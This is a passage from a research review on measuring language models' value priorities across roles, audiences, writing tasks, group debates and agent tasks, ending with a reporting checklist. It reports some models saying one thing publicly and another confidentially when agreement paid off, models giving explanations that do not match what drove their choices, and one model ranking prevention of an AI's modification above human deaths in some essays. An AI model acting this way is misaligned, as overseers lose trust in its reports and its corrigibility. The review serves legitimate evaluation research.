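Each percentage covers about 75 turns from 15 debates, so small differences between models mean little. The explanations changed along with the decisions. A program that checks texts for logical contradictions found them between the public and confidential messages in 2.1% of turns without added background and 19.4% when agreement was useful. In the surveys, participants were more sceptical in their confidential answers and acknowledged more social pressure. One participant in the promotion debate wrote confidentially that it had sided with the committee to honour its sponsor's influence, although the evidence for the promotion was still too weak.

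Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential answer as another output, produced for a different stated audience, and explicitly decline to call it the model's real opinion. They claim only that the audience affects what the model writes. The promise of confidentiality is itself part of the setting. In fiction and memoirs, people who speak off the record often admit doubts that they hid in public, so a model that plays its part well might write such an admission whatever it would favour unprompted. Both answers also came from a model in a role, so a researcher would have to ask the same question without the role to learn whether the confidential answer matches the baseline position.

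A low divergence between a model's public and confidential answers doesn't necessarily show firmness. The divergence is zero if the model gives way in both settings, and also if it gives way in neither. Claude's 9% could reflect either pattern, so a researcher should also compare each answer with the one the model gives when agreeing brings no advantage.

For the job-cuts case, the colleague could answer the employee once with the manager reading and once in confidence. If the colleague told the employee only in confidence, that would show that the audience affects the answer, much as descriptions of a judge led models to defend a different side. It wouldn't show that the model valued honesty less when the manager was reading, because the model might be staying silent to avoid reprisals.

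### Roles, pressure and criticism

Roles change models' verdicts more predictably than audiences do. Zhang and colleagues tested roles with 1,440 conflict questions, built from 12 pairs of Schwartz's values and 36 scenarios. They had already found that the ten models' priorities shifted between a questionnaire and the conflicts. This time, the models answered neutrally, as someone who would favour one value, and as someone who would oppose it. In a scenario about mass surveillance, for example, the roles were a security official and a civil-rights activist.

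A judge model scored how well each answer fitted a given value. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest in the supportive role, lower in the neutral answer and lowest in the opposing role. Scores in the supportive and opposing roles differed by an average of 2.46 points on a six-point scale. When GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were told directly to treat one value as supreme, they put that value first in all 20 cases. Under neutral prompts, both had ranked hedonism and power ninth or tenth.

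Zhang and colleagues infer that a model's expressed priorities are not fixed. That is true, but all three readings predict that a model told to argue as an activist will do so. As with assigned debates, the cases where models don't fully follow their assigned role are more informative. Security scores changed least between the two roles (1.58 points) and power scores changed most (3.20). Security was also the only value that kept an above-average score when the role opposed it.

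The pressure prompt gives stronger evidence of context dependence because it doesn't name a value to favour. The researchers told the models that delay would cause the whole system to fail, that they couldn't compromise and that they had to choose immediately. Compared with the ordinary conflicts, the relative priority of security rose and that of hedonism fell in all ten models. Achievement rose in nine, while tradition and stimulation each fell in nine. Milder and stronger versions of the prompt produced a similar pattern in Qwen3-Max. Someone who thinks the ordering is stable could reply that security matters more in an emergency, so some of the shift may be a sensible response to higher stakes.

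When the researchers asked for criticism, endorsement scores for self-direction and universalism stayed at zero or above in all ten models, and those for security and benevolence did so in five. The other six values scored below zero in every model. Power and conformity scored slightly below zero even when the prompt asked for praise, which suggests that models can argue for a value on request without endorsing it warmly.

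Models can defend a value against criticism without giving it priority over other values. They defended self-direction in principle but gave it less weight under pressure, and did the opposite with achievement. Researchers who want to know which value a model puts first in a conflict should therefore give more weight to its choices than to its defences. These experiments also tested single models on isolated conflicts between two values, with no opponent who could reply, so they can't show which values would keep their priority in an exchange.

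### A different job for the same model

Most users ask a model to write something rather than assign it a persona, and the writing task may also affect its choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of options, collecting over 1.2 million choices. Each question appeared either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) before it chose.

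In one experiment, researchers asked language models which of two countries had, for example, better vibes or a higher life expectancy. The models' choices differed significantly between writing tasks in 37% of pairwise comparisons, and the share was the same for Llama-3.3-70B alone. For that model, paraphrases had a significant effect in 10% of comparisons, and changes in sampling temperature had one in 5%, about what chance would produce.

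All five models also shifted in the same direction. They favoured countries of the Global South more than usual in video-blog scripts, and countries of the Global North more than usual when they answered without a task. Asking the question on its own is therefore one more setting rather than a neutral baseline, and its results were unusual in this experiment.

A second experiment used 50 outcomes based on Mazeika and colleagues' list. Rankings from different tasks were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of tasks. Still, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, usually ranked preventing a person's death above preventing the modification of an AI, but in school essays it reversed this order for deaths in six of seven world regions.

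The tasks affected exchange rates even more than ranks. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest exchange rate across the five tasks by the smallest. The typical ratio was 2.47, and for human lives measured in money it was 1.89. Some of this spread would appear even if the task had no effect, because the ratio uses the highest and lowest of five uncertain estimates. The average difference between two tasks, a factor of 1.55, is probably a better guide. In the job-cuts negotiation, a difference of that size could change an exchange rate of two steps of disclosure per step of confidentiality to about three.

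When a model's choices change with the task, either its preferences or its guess about what the user wants could be changing. A video blogger speaks in the first person, so the model might choose what it expects that blogger to prefer. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open and argue that the practical result is the same. They are right for predicting how a model will choose in a particular product. But the difference matters a great deal for deciding whether the model's priorities depend on context or it is playing a role.

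### Whether one ordering survives

Defenders of a stable ordering can accept most of these results, because models should follow roles, respond to emergencies and waver when two values are nearly tied. The ordering needs to explain only the behavior that stays the same, and much of it does. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96% of the Reddit posts. In forced choices reported in *Measuring the Authority Stack*, models from several companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, all placed security or universalism first and power or hedonism last. Very different outcomes kept their order across writing tasks, and a few values remained stable even when the prompt invited criticism.

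Differences between models also persist when the setting changes. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 scenarios that set religious against secular values or obedience against personal freedom. The models chose the secular or freer option much more often when judging another person's behaviour (80%) than when acting as an agent (57%). Yet the models' rankings agreed across roles, topics, languages and temperatures more than would be expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both scales. Models in the middle of the rankings were less stable, and one moved from 19th to fourth.

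Part of that stability may come from the test's design. The options always appeared in the same order, and the secular or freer option was second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would score high in every setting, whatever its values. The researchers found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but they didn't keep its details. They plan to repeat the test with both orders.

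A lasting difference between models is also weaker than a stable ordering within one. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your role!*, borrowed two terms from psychology for this. Rank-order stability means that one participant always scores higher on a value than another. Ipsative stability means that a participant's own values keep their order. A model can have the first without the second, as in this invented example:

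| Setting | Model A answers "tell" | Model B answers "tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a friend | 80% | 60% |
| Workplace assistant | 60% | 40% |
| Staff handbook | 40% | 20% |

Model A always leans further towards honesty than model B, so their rank order never changes. But A puts honesty first in only two settings, and B does so in only one. Kovač and colleagues measured ipsative stability by giving models a values questionnaire after short conversations about unrelated topics such as chess or grammar. The correlation between a model's rankings after different conversations ranged from 0.84 for the best Mixtral model to 0.17 for one version of Llama 2. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better, but Didenko and colleagues' result for newer models covers only rank order.

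The main argument that priorities depend on context is that the changes are too systematic to be noise. Different models shifted the same way under time pressure and in the same writing tasks, and public answers differed from confidential ones only when agreement was useful. The stable part of the ordering also compares very different outcomes, which are easy to rank. The ranks that moved most often were within categories such as animal welfare and human life, where the outcomes are more alike, and this fits the result of the value-ladder test.

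On this evidence, both views are partly right, but about different comparisons. Values that are far apart, such as universalism and power, mostly keep their order in ordinary settings, though a direct instruction can reverse it. Values that are close together, probably including honesty and promise-keeping, can switch order when the setting changes. Most value tests focus on close conflicts, so reports of their results should be especially careful to describe the setting.

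### A stable ranking for each setting

Psychologists faced a similar dispute because people's behaviour varies between situations much more than a simple list of traits would suggest. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, proposed that this variation is part of a person's personality. Someone may reliably do one thing in situation A and another in situation B, and averaging the two would hide the pattern that distinguishes this person from others.

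A model might consistently favour honesty when it advises a friend and promise-keeping when it works as a company's assistant. Its priorities would depend on context but would be predictable to anyone who knew the context. To show this, a researcher has to find that the model's rankings differ between settings and stay the same within each setting.

Generalizability theory, a statistical method for separating sources of variation in test scores, can measure both. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to apply it when language models rate texts, and the same approach works for value scores. Suppose a researcher scores ten values using several sets of stories in each of several settings. The generalizability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and shows how well the resulting ranking would carry over to other settings:

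$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_v}{\sigma^2_v + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{vc}}{n_c} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{vs}}{n_c n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_c n_s n_r}}$$

Here σ²_v is the variance between the values' average scores, σ²_vc is the variance from changing the setting, σ²_vs is the variance from changing the stories within a setting, and σ²_e is the variance between runs. The researcher uses *n*_c settings, *n*_s sets of stories per setting and *n*_r runs per set.

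Suppose the four variances are 4, 4, 2 and 10. With one setting, ten sets of stories and five runs of each, the coefficient is 0.48. If the ranking is meant to apply only to that setting, the variance from the setting counts as signal and the coefficient rises to 8 / 8.4, or 0.95. The ranking is therefore very reliable in that setting but a poor guide to others. Increasing the runs to a hundred per set would raise the 0.48 only to 0.49, while using five settings would raise it to 0.82. Agreement between any number of runs in one setting therefore can't settle the dispute.

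If the model ranks its values the same way in every setting, σ²_vc should be small. If it has a stable ranking within each setting but the ranking differs between settings, σ²_vc should be large, and σ²_vs and σ²_e should be small. If σ²_vs and σ²_e are the largest, the model has no dependable ranking even within a setting.

Defenders of the middle position can explain away any failure. If a model's ranking changes between two Reddit posts, they can call the posts different settings, and with enough settings every choice fits some ranking. Researchers should define the settings before they collect data, then test each ranking on new examples. They should also create each setting in more than one way, since a result from one video-blog prompt may be due to that prompt's wording.

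The existing data partly support the middle position. In the country experiment, paraphrases rarely changed Llama-3.3-70B's choices within a writing task, but a new task often did. The researchers also compared public and confidential answers under two versions of the same kind of pressure, one where agreement was useful because of the past and one where it was useful for the future. The public and confidential answers of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro diverged about as often in both versions. The rate of divergence fell from 37% to 8% for Qwen 3.5 and from 31% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so "agree in public when it is useful" is too broad a rule for those two models.

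A test of how a model ranks honesty and promise-keeping could use three settings (advice to a friend, a workplace assistant and a staff handbook), with two independently written versions of each. The researcher would use the first versions to estimate one ranking per setting and one overall ranking, then use both to predict choices on new stories in the second versions. If the rankings for each setting predict 80% of the choices and the overall ranking predicts 65%, the settings change the model's priorities in a repeatable way. If both predict 65%, the separate rankings only fitted noise or the wording of the first versions. The researcher could then run open debates on the same stories, recording every first answer, to test whether the rankings also hold when an opponent argues against the model's choices.

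## Checking whether the ranking predicts behaviour elsewhere

A ranking can be consistent and still measure something other than priorities. Suppose a model always sides with the narrator, and a researcher writes every version of the job-cuts case from the worried employee's point of view. The model will answer "tell" under every order and paraphrase, and honesty will rank first. If the colleague had been the narrator, the model would have answered "stay silent" just as consistently.

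Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test of values has no answer key, so the best evidence that it is valid is that it predicts behaviour outside the test. If a model's ranking puts honesty above promise-keeping, the model should favour honesty in conflicts, conversations, groups and tasks that weren't used to build the ranking.

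Models rank many values alike, so a ranking of model A's values also has to predict A's behaviour better than the average ranking of other models does. If it doesn't, the test has measured only what models have in common.

### Training that improves consistency alone

One experiment shows how far consistency and validity can separate. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small Gemma 4 model on the dilemmas that had passed their solver test. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, and then judged them in pairs. The training rewarded the arguments that won, on the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on:

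| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

In almost half of the disputes, the trained model's verdict still depended on who was describing the dispute. A researcher who only swapped the options would miss this and conclude that training had given the model firmer priorities. The gain in consistency also did not extend to comparisons of human-written arguments, where swapping the order changed the model's pick in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

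This pattern also appeared without training. Four worked examples in the prompt cut the untrained model's reversals to 2.1%, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. The examples did reduce how often it sided with the narrator, to 26.8%, while randomly chosen examples did not.

The results come from one small model, trained once in each configuration. Recognising the moral of a fable is also a different skill from ranking values, so the figure for siding with the narrator matters most here. It suggests having each party tell the story in turn, which would be easy to add to any value test.

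### From stated priorities to choices

The easiest way to get a ranking is to ask a model directly which value matters more. *Mind the Gap* tested how well these stated rankings match the rankings implied by models' choices in dilemmas, for 24 models and the 16 values from Chiu and colleagues. It measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

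When the models had to pick a side in both the direct questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two tests varied widely from model to model. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the direct questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could give neutral answers in both tests, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

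The explanation is that the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the direct questions, this removed comparisons where a model leaned only weakly, and the remaining ones better predicted its forced choices. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral so often that few verdicts remained. A model that is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas gives only 60 verdicts from which to rank 16 values.

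Reporting only the protocol with the highest correlation would be a mistake, because a correlation of 0.7 covers only cases where the model has to choose, and most users leave it free to answer "it depends". In the job-cuts case, a researcher should report how often the model takes a side and which side it takes when it does.

*Mind the Gap* also included each model's own stated ranking in its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less, and it consistently did so for the Claude models. Models can follow an instruction to put one value first, as Zhang and colleagues found, but a list of 16 priorities seems much harder to apply.

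Models also state priorities when they explain a choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether these explanations match the pattern of the models' choices. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most.

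From 400 problems per theme, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here *p*_A is the probability of choosing option A, *d*_f is the number of levels by which A is ahead on attribute *f*, β_f is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ is a general leaning towards A. Suppose A is one level safer, B is one level more effective, and the weights are 0.9 for safety and 1.4 for efficacy. With no general leaning, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, so the model should choose A 38% of the time. B is the more likely choice, and the inferred reason is efficacy.

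The weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the reason a model named matched the inferred reason only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches were near-ties between two attributes. Freedman and Toni tested which reason mattered more by removing one attribute at a time in 314 cases where the two differed. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice in 59% of these cases, compared with 36% for the named reason. A model's claim in a debate that it puts honesty first is therefore weaker evidence of its priorities than a pattern in its verdicts.

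The same experiment also found that the more repeatable of two measures was the worse guide to the models' behaviour. The researchers either asked each model for a choice directly, or had it score how decisive each attribute was and derived a choice from the scores. Across reordered prompts and repeated samples, the derived choices agreed with one another 84% of the time, compared with 73% for direct choices. But the derived choices matched the choices predicted from the weights only 74% of the time, compared with 87% for direct choices.

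These problems are much tidier than a conflict between values. In the job-cuts case, nobody tells the colleague that honesty is "high" in one option and "medium" in the other, so a model's choices there are probably harder to predict.

### New conflicts and longer conversations

Tim, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, tested whether rankings predict choices in new value conflicts. Tim used questions from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, each of which sets two of some 3,300 values against each other. For each model, Tim fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to 90% of the questions and used it to predict which value the model would favour in the other 10%, repeating this with 50 random splits.

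| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The higher figures may overstate how well the rankings predict behaviour, because the list includes values such as "manipulation" and "ethical negligence", which are easy to place near the bottom. A model that has priorities could still get a low figure, because each value appeared in only about 27 questions on average and many questions were deliberately slanted. A model that follows the slant would be hard to predict from its ranking.

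Tim then tested the rankings in multi-turn conversations using Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. An auditor model talked with the model under test about situations that involved two values, and a grader scored from 1 to 10 how far the model embodied each. Over 20 pairs of values, with four conversations per pair, the value that ranked higher tended to score higher. GPT-4.1-mini was the least predictable of the four models.

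A likely reason is that its scores were closer together. It put "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint" by 1.73 points, which implies it should favour dramatic craft in 85% of conflicts between them. Grok-4 had a gap of 7.10 points, which implies almost 100%. The rankings predicted differences between models less well, correctly identifying which of two models would lean further towards a value for only some pairs.

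This was an easy test for the rankings because Tim picked models whose choices were already predictable and pairs of values on which they had strong preferences. A conflict like honesty against promise-keeping, where the scores may be close, could give a result much nearer to chance. The auditor also wasn't defending a side, so the conversations show little about how well a model keeps to a priority in a debate.

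The rankings did not predict refusals in one test. Tim wrote ten requests that a model might refuse, then reworded them to appeal to values that each model ranked highly. One reworded request appealed to academic excellence, which Grok-4 favours. If the ranking governed refusals, the models should have refused the reworded requests less often, but overall they did not.

The only exception was Grok-4 on a further set of requests that Claude had written, with a p-value of 0.02. Four models and two sets of requests make eight comparisons, and chance would produce at least one result that strong about 15% of the time. Tim's explanation is that training has given models something like firm rules about refusing, which override their other priorities. If so, a ranking could be accurate for ordinary conflicts but fail to predict behaviour where such a rule applies. A rule about confidential information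 could have this effect in the job-cuts case.

### From one model to a group

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers a model gives on its own predict the answers of a group. The six models were mostly small and included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. They rated their agreement with 90 statements about utilitarianism from 1 to 7. Some statements concerned instrumental harm (harm done for a greater good), and others concerned impartial beneficence (equal care for everyone, even when that requires personal sacrifice).

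Each model first rated every statement 12 times on its own. Groups of six then discussed each statement for four rounds, speaking in turn, and the researchers averaged the final ratings. Some groups were six copies of one model, and others had one copy of each model. For most models, the group scores differed from the solo scores, often because the group had moved towards one end of the scale. Okawa's equation predicts this pattern when conformity is strong.

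Erisken and colleagues conclude that solo answers do not generally predict group answers. Their statistical test supports only the narrower claim that the two sets of scores differ. If every group ended up one point further from neutral than its members started, the scores would differ, but anyone who knew this rule could predict the group's answer exactly from the solo answers. To test prediction, a researcher would estimate such a rule from some statements and check how well it predicts group answers on others.

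The design may also have enlarged the difference. The researchers chose a prompt under which most groups agreed by the fourth round, which favours conformity. Models in groups answered four times while solo models answered once, so reconsidering may account for part of the change.

A judge model classified the reasons that models gave for their answers. It attributed convergence to peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude but only 0.2% of those from Gemini. Stated reasons have the weakness that Freedman and Toni found, but a gap this large suggests that any rule for predicting group behaviour has to be specific to the model.

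Group discussion did not remove the effects of wording either. Erisken and colleagues reversed each statement, so that, for example, a duty to share food equally with a stranger became a duty to keep one's own supply. They also reversed the answer scale so that each number kept its meaning. Most models' scores for instrumental harm shifted considerably, both alone and in groups, sometimes crossing neutral. Llama's shifted on impartial beneficence instead. Agreement within a group is therefore no evidence that the group has a priority, since all its members may be responding to the same phrase.

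*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found a more consistent change. Six models rated moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies, which discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help several, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in groups, although for GPT-4.1 the change was significant only in groups of three. The odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly for dilemmas with indirect harm.

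If group discussion always shifts models' answers in the same direction, a researcher can correct for the shift, which makes solo answers more useful for predicting the group's answers. But the correction applied to one kind of dilemma and not to another, so a researcher would have to estimate it from conflicts like the ones the group will face. A correction measured on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several could not be used for dilemmas about honesty and promises.

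### From choices to actions

Rankings can predict choices very well when the new choices resemble the old ones. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, rankings of countries, religions, animals and policies predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices by seven models. The study then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won.

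Blind judges preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. They could detect differences in effort, since a direct appeal to do well raised the figure to 76.8%. Work also got worse when the prize would fund a plainly harmful cause. Neither insensitive judges nor models ignoring what the prize would fund can therefore explain the missing effect.

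This result limits what a ranking means, since a model can put honesty first when values conflict without writing a better translation to earn money for an honest cause. The same paper summarises work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Rankings seem to predict other decisions better than they predict effort.

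Persistence may be an exception. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error, and the researchers counted each model's attempts before it stopped. Models made more attempts for recipients they had rated as more likeable. The correlation between rating and number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Trying again is a decision, which may be why preferences showed in persistence but not in the quality of the writing. Even the highest correlation leaves more than 60% of the variation in attempts unexplained.

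Researchers can avoid having to infer a model's actions from its choices by making it act on them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. The models shared several preferences, such as explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The design would also suit priorities between values, which are different from preferences between tasks. For example, a model that chose to tell the employee would have to write and send the message.

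In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed value conflicts inside tasks that agents carry out with software tools. The conflict appeared only as the agent worked, whereas most earlier tests describe it in the question. A judge model then scored the whole sequence of actions for each value. When the researchers gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, the two formats produced clearly different value profiles.

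Dong and colleagues conclude that an agent's values differ from those of the model it runs on. Some of the difference could come from the scoring, since the multiple-choice tests record a choice and the agent tests rely on a judge's ratings. The result still counts against using multiple-choice rankings to predict what agents will do. The software around the model, such as Codex or Claude Code, also affected the value profile, so a ranking of an agent's values should name both the software and the model.

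The 14 models in the main experiment acted on similar priorities. Either care or loyalty ranked first among five moral values for 11 of them. When models are this similar, the average ranking of the others is already a good guess at any one model's priorities.

### The nearest thing to a direct check

No published study appears to have tested whether a ranking from debates or negotiations between models predicts the same models' later actions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen, for example, coded the values that models cited and inherited during debates, but their results describe only the debates.

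Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, come closest. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games in which private gain can conflict with other goals. The players contributed to a common fund, contributed to prevent a shared loss, or drew on a shared resource. The same models also completed 15 tests of preferences (ten established ones and five that the researchers designed), in which they made single choices such as how to divide money. The researchers described both kinds of behaviour with one formula, shown here without its scaling factor:

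$$U = m\left[(1-a)X + aY\right] - q\,|X - Y| + eE$$

*X* is the model's own payoff, *Y* is its partner's and *E* is the benefit to the environment. *m*, *q* and *e* are the model's weights on money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff. If *a* is 0.5, a token for the partner counts as much as a token for the model, but if *a* is 0.05, the partner would have to gain 19 tokens to make up for one that the model lost.

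All three models had an *a* of about 0.5 in the preference tests but close to zero in every game, and their weight on the environment was also lower in the games. Predictions based on the preference tests consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves, but estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others.

This gives some support to measuring priorities through interaction, because behaviour in one interaction helped predict behaviour in another. However, the partners in these games followed scripts that the models could read, and the games involved no argument or bargaining. The researchers also carried over estimates of the models' habits, such as repeating the last move, and not only of their preferences. Some of the predictive value may come from those habits, or from the models mostly pursuing their own payoff in all three games.

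A direct check would be easy to set up. A researcher could rank a model's values from open debates and negotiations, then have the same model work as an office assistant with access to email and confidential files. In some tasks, an employee would write to ask about cuts described in one of the files. The researcher would compare what the model sends with three predictions, one from the debates and negotiations, one from the model's answers alone, and one from the average ranking of other models.

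Suppose these predictions are right in 75%, 74% and 70% of 400 tasks. Each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the exchanges would have added no detectable accuracy over the model's solo answers. They would be worth running only if they predicted something that solo answers don't, such as what the model does when the manager writes back to object.

### A reporting checklist

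Until someone runs such a check, readers have to judge a ranking by how its authors produced it. A report of a debate or negotiation test should include at least the following:

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model versions, settings and surrounding software | Readers apply the ranking to a system that behaves differently |
| The list of values, their definitions and the pairs tested | Readers can't tell measured comparisons from inferred ones |
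| The source of the scenarios, any filtering, and whether a compromise was possible | Easy or lopsided conflicts determine the result |
| Speaking order, what each model saw, the number of rounds and any instruction to agree or win | Conformity passes for a priority |
| Each model's answers alone, with the number of runs | Nobody can tell who changed sides, or how often chance would produce a change |
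| Assigned stances, with results for both sides | Obedience passes for a preference |
| Refusals, neutral answers and compromises | The ranking rests on a few decisive verdicts |
| The coder's error rate for each value | Labelling mistakes create a ranking |
| Win rates for each pair, with margins of error | A single score hides cycles and near-ties |
| Separate results for each narrator, wording, role and audience | An average hides reversals |
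| Accuracy on new conflicts and in new settings, next to simple guesses | Repeatability passes for prediction |
| Which later actions the researchers tested, if any | Readers assume that the ranking predicts conduct |
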